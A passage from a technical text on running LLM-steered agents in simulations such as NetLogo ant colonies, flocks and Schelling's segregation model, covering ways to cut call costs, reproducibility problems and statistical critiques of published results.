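The Schelling calls are unusually easy to speed up. Because an agent's call only classifies its neighbours, the program could send all 320 calls together without the conflicts that parallel calls cause among ants. It could also avoid most of the calls by storing and reusing replies. Each neighbour describes itself with one of two sentences, and an agent has at most eight neighbours. If the program sorts these sentences, an agent from either group can have 45 possible lists of neighbours, which makes 90 prompts for the two groups. Sending each prompt to the LLM once would take 11 minutes instead of 40 hours.

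The same method reduces the ants' 50,000 calls to at most 144, which cost about one cent. It works only if a reply depends on nothing but the text of the prompt, which is true of stateless calls but not of agents with memories. Storing one reply per prompt also removes the variation between replies. If GPT-4o would answer "left" 70 per cent of the time and "right" 30 per cent, every ant given that prompt would go the same way for the whole run. The program can instead store 20 replies to each prompt and draw one at random each time, which takes at most 2,880 calls and keeps the proportions approximately right.

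Birds' prompts almost never repeat, because the encoder gives positions to two decimals. Coarser rounding would still leave many possible prompts. If the encoder gave each neighbour's position to the nearest patch and its heading relative to the bird's own to the nearest 10 degrees, one neighbour could appear in about 2,800 ways within a vision radius of 5, and two neighbours in about four million. An encoder that gave only the direction to the neighbours' centre and their average heading, each to the nearest 10 degrees, plus a warning when a bird is too close, would produce about 2,600 texts. However, the encoder would then be doing the arithmetic, as with the ants.

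A table of stored replies is a rule that the simulation can use without an LLM. If there are too many states to list, a modeller can record prompts and replies from a few runs and fit a small function to them, such as a decision tree. The function is reliable only for states like those in the recordings. A bird it steers slightly wrong ends up in positions that no LLM-steered bird reached, so the modeller has to run the simulation with the function, send the new prompts to the LLM and fit again. Both the table and the function also preserve the mistakes that one model made when the replies were recorded. The modeller can see these mistakes in a table, but after correcting them, the simulation reflects how the modeller thinks an ant behaves and not how the LLM would steer it.

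### Archetypes: one group, one probability

Simulations of people can use the same idea at a much larger scale. Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On The Limits of Agency in Agent-based Models*, simulated 8.4 million inhabitants of New York City during the Covid-19 pandemic. They put all agents with the same relevant characteristics, such as age, gender and income band, into one group, which they call an archetype. The program asks the LLM a yes-or-no question, such as whether a person like this would stay at home, *M* times for each archetype. The share of "yes" answers becomes the group's probability,

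*p* ≈ (number of "yes" answers) / *M*,

and each agent in the group then makes its own random draw with that probability. The number of calls depends on the number of archetypes, questions and repetitions, but not on the number of agents. With *M* = 3, about 400 calls to GPT-3.5 were enough to decide whether each working adult would go to work.

The prompt also included the number of new cases, the months since the pandemic began and any stimulus payment. As Chopra and colleagues added this information, the simulated willingness to work followed official employment figures more closely. The correlation over time was positive in three of the city's five boroughs.

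They then compared three kinds of agent as forecasters, giving those that used an LLM a budget of 300 calls per step. The table gives mean squared errors, so lower is better.

| Agents' decisions come from | Agents simulated | Error, unemployment | Error, infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archetypes | 8.4 million | 24.6 | 95 |
| Coded rules | 8.4 million | 41.1 | 2,915 |
| One LLM call per agent | 300 | 57.0 | 4,312 |

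Archetypes also took 95 per cent less running time than one call per agent. The last row shows the result when a fixed budget limits a modeller to 300 simulated people for a whole city. It cannot show whether archetypes behave like 8.4 million individually steered agents, because nobody could afford to run those.

The comparison with the coded rules is also less favourable to the LLM than the infection errors suggest. Mobility data shaped the contacts in all versions, but the coded version's infection equation has no term for staying at home, whereas the archetype version adds one that responds to case numbers. A coded rule under which people isolate more as cases rise might have achieved much of the same improvement, but Chopra and colleagues did not test one. They acknowledge that an LLM may have learned about the events it simulates from its training data.

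A small *M* also makes each group's probability imprecise. With three replies, it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If the LLM's true rate is one half, an archetype of 84,000 people will have at least 14,000 too many or too few at home. Drawing each person's decision individually does not correct this, because every draw uses the same wrong probability. Errors in different archetypes partly cancel. In a test with one, three and six replies, more replies considerably improved the results with GPT-3.5.

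Drawing a new random number for each agent every week also removes habits. With *p* = 0.5, an infection can reach the whole group if everyone stays at home half of the time, but only half of the group if the other half always stays at home. A modeller can keep the habits by giving each agent a fixed random number at the start and comparing it with *p* every week, which needs no further model calls.

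### Calling less often

The number of ticks is partly the modeller's choice. *Science Utopia?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates academic careers in one-year steps. Its 61 simulated worlds contain over 40,000 researchers and about 390,000 researcher-years. A 32-billion-parameter model running on the team's own hardware wrote 1.2 million peer reviews, or about three per researcher per year. Ten ants in five runs already produce 50,000 decisions because each ant decides at every step. Yearly steps assume that nothing within a year would change a decision, which is plausible when a researcher chooses a topic but not when a bird steers within a flock.

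A program can also call the LLM only when something happens. In Smallville, characters carry out a plan until it ends or they meet someone. For an ant, the natural trigger is a change in the text of its prompt, and for a bird it could be a neighbour coming into view. The birds' turning limits apply per tick, however, so a bird that decides every fifth tick can turn only a fifth as fast as the coded birds, unless the modeller raises its limit or spreads each turn over the ticks in between.

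Where agents call rarely, software can exploit the gaps. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleSim*, address a shortage of memory on the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model. Each agent may have its own history and its own adjustments to the model, and together these do not fit. Their system estimates how soon each agent will call again and keeps in memory the data of those that will call soonest. For agents moving through a shared space, the estimate is

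*D* = min(time left in the current action, distance to the nearest other agent / speed).

An agent gets a *D* of 6 if it has 20 ticks of its plan left and another agent is 12 patches away, closing in at 2 patches per tick. The system ran up to 1.74 times faster than SGLang, a general program for serving LLMs. A bad estimate can only slow the run, because it affects which data the GPU holds and not what the agents do. Pan and colleagues contrast this with an earlier system that lets some agents run ahead of others, on the assumption that the actions in between do not affect later replies, which is false in many simulations. Neither method would help the ants, since all ten call the model at every tick and none has data of its own.

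### Making each call cheaper

Providers charge less for repeated text and for requests that can wait. When a prompt begins with exactly the same text as a recent one, the provider can reuse its earlier computation. According to *Silent and Costly* (2026), this prompt caching cuts the price of the repeated tokens to roughly a tenth and can reduce the delay by up to 80 per cent. The match has to start at the first token, so an encoder that opens each prompt with the tick number gets no discount. The ants' prompts correctly begin with the standing instructions, but they are too short to be cached, because providers have generally required at least 1,024 tokens.

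The caching discount matters more for agents with a memory, and it can make a full history cheaper than a shortened one, contrary to the usual advice. An ant with a full history sends 50 million tokens over 1,000 ticks, which would cost $5.00 at Haiku 5.5's price, or about $0.50 if the provider caches the growing history. A window with only the latest 100 ticks sends 9.5 million tokens but costs $0.95, because it drops its oldest entry at every tick and the text after the standing instructions never matches the cache. The full history also gave better results in Mittal's tests. At 1,000 ticks, though, its prompt reaches 100,000 tokens, and Willison notes that Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much above that limit.

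Stored text also expires, and Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists separate prices for keeping it five minutes or an hour. If 320 agents take turns at 7.3 seconds each, 39 minutes pass between one agent's calls, so only the more expensive one-hour storage would still hold its history.

On the same price list, batch processing halves all token prices. The customer submits many requests together, and the provider answers them when it has capacity, possibly hours later. This is too slow for a closed loop that needs each tick's answers before it can start the next. If each tick waited an hour for its batch, 1,000 ticks would take about six weeks. Batches do suit calls that don't depend on one another, such as the ants' 144 prompts.

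Another kind of batching puts several decisions into one prompt. Jin and colleagues did this for research funding, where one call ranks up to 25 applications. This suits ranking because a real panel also compares applications. If one prompt described all ten ants, the program would send the instructions once instead of ten times, but GPT-4o could then use what one ant smells to steer another.

A local model has no token price, but it may be no faster. Before running their simulation, Blando and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3.5 on small classification tasks. The versions with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters made mistakes or got stuck, while those with 4 and 9 billion passed every check. On a laptop, the 4-billion version took about 12 seconds to classify three neighbours. The care-home study discussed below used a larger model, Llama 3 8B, and measured about 0.2 seconds per call. The hardware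 and tasks differ, but hidden reasoning probably explains much of the gap. Blando and colleagues left the reasoning mode at its default setting and suggest testing the model with it switched off. At 0.2 seconds per call, the 40-hour Schelling run would take 65 minutes.

Jimenez-Romero and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a small model for the ants. This needs examples of good decisions, most obviously from the coded ants, but a model trained on those would only reproduce Wilensky's rules more slowly. Training on a large model's replies avoids that, though for the ants a table of 144 replies does the same job.

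### Every agent, some agents or one rule

All these methods make the LLM cheaper without changing its role. The modeller can instead give it a smaller role. The choices for the ants compare as follows, assuming Haiku 5.5's prices, no hidden reasoning and one second per call.

| What the LLM decides | Calls in five runs | Price | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action of all ten ants | 50,000 | $3.00 | 14 hours |
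| Every action of five ants | 25,000 | $1.50 | 7 hours |
| Only the turns of all ten ants | 50,000 | $1.90 | up to 14 hours |
| The evaporation rate, every 100 ticks | 50 | under 1 cent | 1 minute |

Having the model control every agent makes sense when studying how a population of LLMs behaves, but it exposes the whole simulation to the shared mistakes described in the previous section.

In a hybrid population, the modeller must decide which agents get the LLM. Jimenez-Romero and colleagues fixed the two groups at the start. In simulations of public opinion, however, the few agents who matter most may change during a run. *GASim* (2026) gives the LLM to "core" agents and runs the others on coded rules in parallel. Hybrid frameworks traditionally chose core agents by their number of connections, which misses opinion leaders who emerge later. GASim chooses agents whose neighbours hold diverse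 opinions and revises the choice as opinions change. This assumes that an agent whose neighbours hold similar opinions behaves predictably enough for a rule.

Using the LLM for fewer simulated users can save a lot of time. *Integrating LLM and Diffusion-Based Agents for Social Simulation* (2025) measured how long LLM requests were running while different systems simulated the spread of an item on social media. AgentSociety, which processes interactions across the whole population, took 353 seconds per item on one dataset and 2,613 on another. The paper's own system, TriSim, which uses the LLM for only a limited number of users, took 21 and 560 seconds.

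The LLM can also take over one rule inside an agent, as in the Schelling model of Blando and colleagues, or a few rules. In Jin and colleagues' simulation, the LLM chooses research topics and papers and writes reviews, while code applies the acceptance quotas, keeps the budgets and removes researchers who run out of money. Jin and colleagues can therefore change a funding rule without changing how the simulated researchers make decisions. In the ant model, NetLogo already tracks whether there is food on the patch and whether the ant is in the nest, so code could handle picking up food, dropping it and marking the trail, while GPT-4o would choose only the turn. This saves little time, since the number of calls stays the same, but a wrong reply could no longer leave a false trail.

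### Letting the LLM adjust the whole simulation

When an LLM sets the parameters of a simulation, such as the evaporation rate, the number of calls need not depend on the number of agents. But a modeller can also choose these parameters by ordinary search, without an LLM, for example by running the coded ants with 20 evaporation rates and five seeds each and picking the best rate. An LLM is worth adding only if it can use information that a search over numbers would miss.

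Zhong, Su and Witbrock (2026), in *Separating Diagnosis from Control*, tested a setup in which an LLM assesses the agents and fixed formulas change the parameters. They simulated a care home with 30 elderly residents for 200 days. Each resident has a loneliness score between 0 and 1. Social events lower everyone's score, and home visits lower the scores of residents above a threshold. Three parameters control these measures: the intensity of the events, the threshold for visits, and the probability that a resident above it gets a visit.

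Every seven days, Llama 3 8B receives a description of each resident with a score above 0.6, usually 8 to 12 people. For each resident, it returns a risk level and two priorities between 0 and 1, one for events and one for visits. Code then averages each priority across these residents. If the average for visits exceeds 0.75, the threshold for visits falls by 0.02 and the probability of a visit rises by 0.05, within fixed limits. If the average for events exceeds 0.75 and more than 40 per cent of residents are at high risk, the intensity of events rises by 0.05. Calling the model weekly for only the high-scoring residents takes between 220 and 340 calls per run, compared with 6,000 if it steered every resident every day.

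Zhong and colleagues compared this design with four others on four random seeds they had not used during development. In one of the other designs, which they call the black-box condition, the LLM received the population averages and set the parameters itself, within the same limits.

| Who sets the parameters | Mean final loneliness | Advantage of the diagnosis design |
|---|---|---|
| LLM diagnoses, formulas adjust | 0.607 | – |
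| Nobody: fixed moderate settings | 0.674 | 10.0% |
| LLM diagnoses, code switches events between two levels | 0.680 | 10.7% |
| LLM sets the values directly | 0.687 | 11.7% |
| No intervention | 0.717 | 15.3% |

The formulas contain no step that raises the threshold or lowers the probability of a visit, so these settings can move in only one direction. In all four runs, the probability rose from 0.3 to its limit of 0.5 by day 134, the threshold fell from 0.6 to its limit of 0.4 by day 176, and the intensity of events never changed. The design won by giving more visits to more people. Zhong and colleagues instead credit the stability of the formulas, since the settings moved steadily while the LLM's own choices went up and down.

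The simulation has no penalty for visits, and its rules make them reduce loneliness. A fixed policy with the most generous settings from the first day would probably have done at least as well as the LLM, but Zhong and colleagues did not test one. Their fixed policy used the strictest threshold allowed. A fairer test would penalize each visit or give every condition the same number of visits.

Their sensitivity test supports this. Changing the 40 per cent condition or the maximum step had no effect, but raising the required priority from 0.75 to 0.85 brought loneliness back up to 0.680, about the level of the fixed policy. The whole gain thus depends on whether an 8-billion-parameter model's average priority passes one threshold. The test also gave 0.636 for the standard settings on two of the four seeds, so the other two must have averaged about 0.578. That gap is too wide for the reported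 standard deviation of 0.020. Either the runs did not repeat exactly or one of the figures is wrong.

The design is better supported than its score. Anyone can trace a change in the visiting rules to an average priority above 0.75, which is impossible when an LLM sets the value directly. But it is still just as hard to establish why the LLM gave a resident a priority of 0.8. The simulation already stores each resident's loneliness, so a rule that increased visits whenever enough residents exceeded a loneliness of 0.6 would be fully traceable. Comparing that rule with the LLM's diagnosis would show whether the diagnosis adds anything.

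### Simulations that stand in for a factory

In industry, the simulated system has a real counterpart, so an error can affect real equipment. A digital twin is a software model of a plant that stays synchronized with it through sensor data. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* places the twin between the LLM and the machines, so the LLM never addresses a machine directly. The twin provides a description of the plant's current state, which serves as the encoder's output, and a list of operations the LLM may request, which serves as the schema.

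The prototypes in this dissertation call the LLM when an event in the plant requires a decision, since a machine that is running normally needs no new instructions. They also use simulation to find parameters, so the LLM can try several settings before anything changes in the plant. Each trial takes one LLM call and one simulation run, however many machines the twin contains.

This use requires a more accurate simulation than the ants do. An encoder that misleads an ant reduces the food the colony collects, but if the twin differs from the plant, the LLM can find a setting that works only in the twin. The dissertation lists the dependence on precise digital models among its main limitations, along with the computing power that LLMs need, and its approach keeps people involved where safety is at stake.

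## Reproducing a run and testing what it shows

NetLogo generates all its random numbers from a seed, so two runs of the coded ant colony with the same seed match on every tick. When the program also calls a hosted model, the seed fixes only NetLogo's part of the run. A modeller then needs another way to repeat a run and enough runs to tell a real effect from chance.

### Why the seed is no longer enough

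At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should produce the same reply. In practice the scores can vary slightly, because each one is a sum of many rounded products and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. On a provider's hardware, the order can change with the number of other customers' requests in the same batch. This variation can change the reply only when two tokens, such as "left" and "right", have almost equal scores.

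Running the model locally removes variation caused by other customers' requests, but not every source of variation. Blando and colleagues set the temperature to zero on their own machine and still ran each preliminary check three times, because the output of the software that generates tool calls can vary. In every set that finished, all three runs had the same outcome, though the team compared only whether the calls were correct.

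In a closed loop, one different reply can change the whole run. Jimenez Romero's ant code draws a random number for a turn only when the reply contains "random". If GPT-4o returns "random" in one run and "left" in the next, the first run uses one extra number from the seeded sequence. From then on, every ant, including those controlled by coded rules, gets different numbers, and the ants act in a different order on the next tick.

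If each of the 10,000 calls in a run has a chance δ of returning something different the second time, the chance that two runs match throughout is

(1 − δ)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

With δ at one in 10,000 this is 37 per cent, and with δ at one in 1,000 it is practically zero.

### The model behind the name

Providers can also change which snapshot a model name refers to. The ant code calls a dated snapshot, "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". The bird code by Jimenez Romero calls plain "gpt-4o", and a May 2024 snapshot is mentioned only in a comment. Anyone who runs the bird code later gets whichever snapshot the name refers to that day, if OpenAI still offers one.

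A fixed model name is safer, but providers eventually withdraw old snapshots. The service around a model can also change, and Fan attributes the later drop in one of Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores to such a change.

Some settings in the published code also differ from those reported in the study. The journal version, Jimenez-Romero (2025), gives the language model's temperature in the ant simulation as 0.0, but the code sets it to 0.1. The bird code creates 50 birds, but the reported flock had 30. It is therefore unclear whether the ant code's settings produced the results.

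The difference between temperatures of 0.0 and 0.1 is small for most prompts. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the tenth power. If "left" has a probability of 60 per cent and "right" 40 per cent at temperature 1, the ratio becomes 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and "right" appears in 1.7 per cent of replies at 0.1. If the split is 51 to 49, "right" still appears in 40 per cent. The choice matters only when the top tokens are almost equally likely, but an ant-colony simulation can send the model the same such prompt thousands of times.

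### Replaying a run from its log

Both programs can replay a run without calling the model. During a live run of the ant code, NetLogo prints each LLM-steered ant's number, whether the parser succeeded, and the actions in the reply. A Python function later reads the saved text for a given tick and returns ten values per ant: its number, whether the parser succeeded, and a yes or no for each of eight actions. If the user switches the LLM off, the ants carry out the recorded actions in the same order and with the same checks as in the live run.

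When an ant turns at random, the log records which way it turned, so the replay doesn't need a random number. The code still draws one and discards it to keep the seeded sequence in step with the original run. Otherwise, the coded ants in a hybrid colony would move differently after the first random turn.

The replay mode for the birds is unfinished. It sets each LLM-steered bird's heading to a variable that nothing in the listing fills. NetLogo starts such variables at 0, which is north, so every LLM-steered bird would fly north. The function that reads the log also defaults to a heading of 0.0 when it finds none, so a replayed bird would turn north where an unreadable reply had left the live bird on its old course.

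A replay is free and lets a modeller measure something new in an old run, such as the number of collisions. It can't show what would have happened with less evaporation, because the model chose the recorded actions in response to different surroundings. For the ants, a table of the model's replies to all 144 possible prompts would show the effect of that change.

Replay also helps isolate variation in the LLM's replies. A modeller can replay the first 500 ticks, switch the LLM back on, and run the remaining 500 ticks ten times. All ten runs share the same history and random number generator state at tick 500, so any difference between them starts with a different reply.

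### What the ants collected

Jimenez-Romero and colleagues compared three colonies of ten ants: one all coded, one all LLM-steered, and one with five of each. They ran each colony for 1,000 ticks with three piles of food, repeated each experiment with five seeds, and counted the units of food in the nest at the end.

| Colony | Average food collected | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
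| Coded | about 85 | about 20 |
| LLM-steered | about 85 | about 7 |
| Hybrid | about 95 | about 12 |

The hybrid's lead is interesting, but five runs are too few to establish it. Welch's *t* compares two averages when the spreads differ:

*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂),

where *m* is a group's average, *s* its standard deviation and *n* its number of runs. Against the coded colony, this is 10 / √(144/5 + 400/5), or about 1.0. Against the LLM-steered colony, it is about 1.6. With groups this small, *t* has to reach about 2.4 for significance at the usual 5 per cent level. If the hybrid were no better than the others, chance would still produce gaps this large in about 37 and 16 per cent of such experiments.

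Jimenez-Romero and colleagues report much stronger evidence, with *p*-values close to zero for both comparisons. They also report a Cohen's *d* of about 0.2, meaning that the averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. With five runs per group, that *d* gives a *t* of about 0.3, which is far from significant. The tests must therefore have treated something other than whole runs as data points, presumably the food total at every tick of every run. That would give 5,000 values per colony and a *t* of 10. But the total at tick 501 is nearly always the same as at tick 500, so the 5,000 values contain little more information than the five runs they come from. The researchers conclude more cautiously, describing only "a promising trend" that needs longer runs.

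The tie between the coded and LLM-steered colonies is just as uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for the difference extends about 24 units either way, so the LLM-steered ants could be a quarter worse or better. They looked more consistent, with a standard deviation of 7 against 20, but five runs per group don't quite establish this, since an ordinary test of the two variances gives a *p*-value of about 0.07.

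A modeller can estimate the number of runs beforehand. To detect a difference *D* four times out of five at the 5 per cent level, each group needs roughly

*n* = 7.84 × (*s*₁² + *s*₂²) / *D*²

runs. For a 10-unit lead, that is about 43 runs of the hybrid and 43 of the coded colony, or about 15 each against the LLM-steered one. The coded runs are free.

The trip times are more informative about how the ants behaved. The LLM-steered ants took 23.0 steps on average to bring food home from the nearest pile, against 21.0 for the coded ants. From the second pile, the averages were 32.3 and 30.2 steps. This gap of about two steps would fit the code, in which only the coded ants turn around when they pick up food.

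The figures for the farthest pile come from very few trips. The hybrid's average, quartiles and standard deviation for the way home match exactly four trips, of 38, 38, 39 and 40 steps. The other published figures fit seven trips for the LLM-steered colony and nine for the coded one. The hybrid found this pile in 61 steps on average, against 123 for the coded ants, but the coded ants' average includes one search of 432 steps. Each colony collected more than 400 units over its five runs, so nearly all the food came from the two nearer piles. The LLM-steered ants thus worked through the food in the same order as the coded colony tends to.

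Jimenez-Romero and colleagues suggest that the hybrid combines efficient rules with more adaptable exploration by the LLM. A simpler explanation is that the two kinds of ant sense pheromone differently, since the encoder drops the limits in Wilensky's rule. To test this, a modeller could build a colony of ten coded ants and give five of them the same pheromone readings that the encoder gives the LLM. If that colony also collected about 95 units, the LLM's judgement would not be needed to explain the hybrid's lead. The modeller could also run the simulation for 2,000 ticks, about as long as the colonies need to exhaust the food, so that the farthest pile counts for more.

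The results also come from a single model, which the researchers chose for its performance. Before June 2024 they tried several others, which often behaved erratically and made ants drop food at random.

### Where the birds flew

The flock experiments had 30 birds, 800 ticks and five seeds. One flock was entirely coded, and in the other the LLM steered five birds. Jimenez-Romero and colleagues found that the clusters stopped changing much after about 500 ticks. They counted two birds as neighbours if they were between 1 and 5 patches apart and their headings differed by at most 15 degrees. These are the averages over all ticks and runs:

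| Birds | Average neighbours | Median |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-steered, in the hybrid flock | 6.27 | 5.40 |
| Coded, in the hybrid flock | 9.23 | 9.44 |
| Coded, in the all-coded flock | 11.42 | 11.24 |

The LLM-steered birds also had far fewer collisions, defined as coming within one patch of another bird. They tended to fly at the edges of flocks. The coded birds in the hybrid flock had fewer neighbours than those in the all-coded flock, partly because the five LLM-steered birds kept further away. Headings differed somewhat more in the hybrid flock than in the all-coded flock (Cohen's *d* = 0.16).

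The collision and neighbour counts are related because both depend on a bird's position in the flock. A bird at the edge has fewer birds to run into, so it will collide less even if it makes no effort to avoid them. The neighbour count also depends on heading, so a bird in the middle of the flock that flies 20 degrees off course has no neighbours by this definition. But the LLM-steered birds were also further from the others on average, which supports the idea that they stayed at the edges.

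The turning limits could explain some of the missing collisions. A coded bird that gets too close turns away by a small angle, 1.5 degrees in the sample prompt, so it often can't avoid the other bird. The LLM-steered birds can turn away sharply because the code doesn't enforce their limits.

The difference between 6.27 and 11.42 neighbours is probably too large to be chance. The study's very low *p*-values add little evidence, because birds in one flock affect one another and the same birds stay close for hundreds of ticks. A proper test would use one average per run.

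The reasons for the gap are fairly easy to investigate because coded birds cost nothing to run. A modeller could give five coded birds one suspected fault at a time, such as false offsets across the world's edge or a cohesion turn toward the neighbours' headings. If a fault sends the coded birds to the outskirts, it is a good candidate for explaining why the LLM-steered birds go there. If none does, the cause is more likely to be the one Jimenez-Romero and colleagues suggest, which is how GPT-4o handles distance.

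### One LLM agent among 320

In July 2026, Blando and colleagues tested whether the single LLM agent in their version of Schelling's model changes how the simulation develops. Agents occupy about 80 per cent of a 20 by 20 grid, and an agent is happy if at least 70 per cent of its neighbours belong to its own group.

Each neighbour sends the LLM the message "Sky is beautiful" or "Fire is beautiful", depending on its group. The LLM's instructions describe it as a member of a blue team or a red team that likes only its own colour, so it has to connect sky with blue and fire with red. It then makes one tool call per neighbour to increase the count of either similar or different agents.

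The program divides the number of similar neighbours by the true number of neighbours and never uses the count of dissimilar ones. If the LLM omits a call for a dissimilar neighbour, this therefore has no effect, but omitting a call for a similar one can make the agent move. If the LLM makes no calls, an agent with neighbours counts as unhappy.

Before the full simulation, the researchers gave four sizes of Qwen3.5 four messages, three times as the blue team and three times as the red team.

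| Model | "I like blue. I do not like red." | "The sky is beautiful. The fire is not" | "The sky is beautiful." | Three neighbours at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8b | Blue right, red hung | Blue right, red wrong | Both wrong | Blue right, red made two calls instead of three |
| 2b | Right | Blue right, red wrong | Right | Both hung |
| 4b | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 9b | Right | Right | Right | Right |

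The 2-billion-parameter model read single sentences fairly well but never finished the task closest to the simulation. A modeller who tested it on one neighbour at a time would have missed this failure. Even the larger models' perfect scores are weak evidence, because six right answers out of six are compatible with an error rate of up to 39 per cent, and the agent in the simulation can have eight neighbours instead of three.

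For the full simulation, the researchers chose the 4-billion-parameter model and used statistical model checking. A program, MultiVeStA, runs the simulation with new seeds until it can estimate a quantity with the required precision. The researchers estimated the share of happy agents at each of 60 steps, requiring a 95 per cent confidence interval at most 0.1 wide. Twenty runs of each version were enough. In both versions, the share rose from about 0.65 to about 1.0, and tests at each step found no significant difference between them.

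The experiment by Blando and colleagues could hardly have detected a change in the dynamics, though they conclude that the LLM caused none. One agent in about 320 can directly alter the share of happy agents by 1/320, or about 0.003, and the interval was about 30 times as wide. Even if the agent also moved wrongly and changed the happiness of all eight of its old neighbours and all eight of its new ones, the share would shift by 17/320, or about 0.05, which is only half the width of the interval.

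Every agent still had its group label, so the program could have directly compared the LLM's count with the true count at each of the 1,220 calls, without extra LLM calls. Another option is to use more LLM agents. About 32 could shift the share by 0.1, but 20 runs would then take more than three days at 7.3 seconds per call, unless the program stored and reused replies.

### The same instruction in other words

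A modeller can rerun a coded model after changing one number and see what that number does. With an LLM, even a change that isn't meant to do anything can alter the result. Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, measured this with a well-known model of opinions. In the Hegselmann–Krause model, each agent holds an opinion between −1 and 1 and adopts the average opinion of its contacts, counting only those within a distance ε of its own:

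*xᵢ*(*t* + 1) = average of *xⱼ*(*t*) over all contacts *j* with |*xᵢ*(*t*) − *xⱼ*(*t*)| ≤ ε.

In the LLM version, the model writes a post for each agent giving the agent's opinion on free markets and planned economies. Each agent then reads its contacts' posts and writes an updated opinion, which another prompt converts back into a number. The researchers restarted the LLM agents from the coded model's state at every step, so errors couldn't accumulate from one step to the next. With 20 agents and a carefully prepared prompt, Llama 2 put agents on the wrong side of the argument in 9 to 16 per cent of cases, depending on how many contacts the agents had.

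They then changed only the prompt that converts text into a number. The original told the model to choose 1 if an opinion favoured one side and −1 otherwise, while the new version offered a choice between 1 and −1. When every agent was in contact with every other, errors rose from 11.8 to 44.0 per cent. A third version, which asked for a score from −5 to 5 in one step instead of asking for the side and then the strength, raised them to 49.3 per cent. Removing line breaks and apostrophes from all the prompts also changed the results, and with Llama 3 it reduced the average error from 2.1 to 1.2 points on the same scale.

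These experiments count less against simulated agents than they first appear to. In the first two changes, the agents' reading and writing stayed the same, and only the conversion into numbers got worse. A simulation with a coded parser, like the ant colony, can't fail this way. The third version removed a step of the model's work as well as changing the wording. The size of the effect also varied. With about half as many contacts, the first change raised errors only from 15.5 to 18.4 per cent.

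The models are also old, and newer ones are probably more robust, although Llama 3 did not consistently improve on Llama 2 in this study. GPT-4o was sensitive to wording in the ant simulation, where adding "only" to one instruction stopped ants without food from going home. But a careful reader would also take the new wording to mean something different, so a test of wording needs variations that a person would agree mean the same thing.

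### What a simulation has to match

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, treat sensitivity of this kind as part of an older problem. Agent-based modellers have long struggled to connect their models to data, and other researchers have managed to replicate few of the models. Some findings turned out to come from software bugs. Larooij and Törnberg argue that LLMs, despite raising hopes of more realistic agents, may make validation harder.

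Nobody can trace why an LLM gave a particular reply to a prompt, and the same prompt may produce a different reply next time. LLMs also misrepresent social groups, often by exaggerating stereotypes. Their training data may describe the effect that a simulation is supposed to produce, in which case an apparently emergent pattern is partly recalled from the literature. In situations unlike anything in their training data, their behaviour can become erratic, and they have no internal way to check it.

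Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 papers on simulating human social behaviour with interacting LLM agents. Researchers validated these simulations by judging whether they looked plausible, comparing them with well-known social patterns, earlier models or human data, or checking their internal consistency. They often relied on plausibility, or on measures only loosely connected to the mechanism of interest. One person coded all the papers, so a second reader might have classified some differently.

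They propose a minimum standard for judging such work. The check must concern what the model is supposed to explain, it must use human data or preregistered experiments, and the results must hold over several runs and, where feasible, over changes in the main parameters. The standard is still useful for the ant and bird simulations, although these are not about people. They are meant to test whether an LLM can replace coded rules, so comparing it with those rules is the right check. Neither simulation uses data from real animals, so the results don't bear on biology. The evidence for robustness is thin, with five seeds, one model and no test of equivalent wordings.

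In the flocking simulation, a modeller could test how much GPT-4o relies on descriptions of flocking from its training by giving it a rule not found in textbooks, such as flying 30 degrees to the left of the neighbours' average heading. If the birds still formed an ordinary flock, GPT-4o would not be following its instructions.

The trade-off between realism and simplicity is clearest in a small model. In the Bass model, which marketing researchers use for the spread of new products, a person who has not yet bought a product does so at a rate of

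*p* + *q* × *F*,

where *F* is the share of people who already have it, *p* is the influence of advertising and *q* the influence of other buyers. With *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.38 per year, sales peak after about 6.2 years, and doubling *q* brings the peak forward to about 4.1. The model is crude, but anyone can see what each number does and fit both to sales data.

If an LLM plays each buyer instead, there is no *q* to change. A modeller can write "your friends recommend it" in the prompt, but the sentence may also affect how rich or cautious the simulated buyer seems. The agents' explanations sound like those of real customers, which makes the simulation more persuasive without making its sales curve more accurate. Larooij and Törnberg write more generally that such models lack both the parsimony of formal models and the empirical validity of data-driven ones.

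The main reply is that a model only needs to be accurate enough for its purpose, which Larooij and Törnberg accept. Jimenez-Romero and colleagues recommend their own method for small exploratory simulations and for teaching. They expect LLMs to be worth their cost mainly where agents need more complex reasoning than ants do. Blando and colleagues use Schelling's model because any effect of adding an LLM would be easy to isolate, and they don't claim that the model needs one.

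That defence is convincing when nobody relies on the simulated outcome, as in testing software, teaching and generating ideas. It is weaker when a modeller wants to explain something. Schelling's model can establish that mild preferences are enough to produce segregation, because the preference is written in the code. If LLM agents segregate, the modeller knows only that one model snapshot with one prompt was enough, and still has to find out which of the model's tendencies caused the segregation. Forecasts and policy advice require a comparison with data from outside the simulation.

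### An order for the tests

The cheapest tests also find the most basic faults, so it makes sense to start with them. For a simulation like the ant colony or the flock, a workable order is:

1. **Encoder and parser.** Write states and replies by hand for which the right result is known, and check the code against them without calling the model. Useful cases are an ant with equally strong pheromone on both sides, a bird whose neighbour is across the edge of the world, and a reply that breaks off before the closing brace. The published code gets all three wrong.

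2. **Single decisions.** Send each of the ants' 144 prompts to the model 20 times and compare the replies with the rules in the system prompt. Twenty right replies out of 20 still allow a true error rate of up to 14 per cent, so the prompts that occur most often in a run deserve more repetitions. For the birds, record a few hundred situations from an all-coded run and measure how many degrees each reply differs from the coded heading, and in which direction.

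3. **Replay.** Save every prompt and raw reply together with the model snapshot and the settings. Then repeat a run from the log. The food total should match the original at every tick, and if it doesn't, either the log leaves out an action or something random lies outside the seed.

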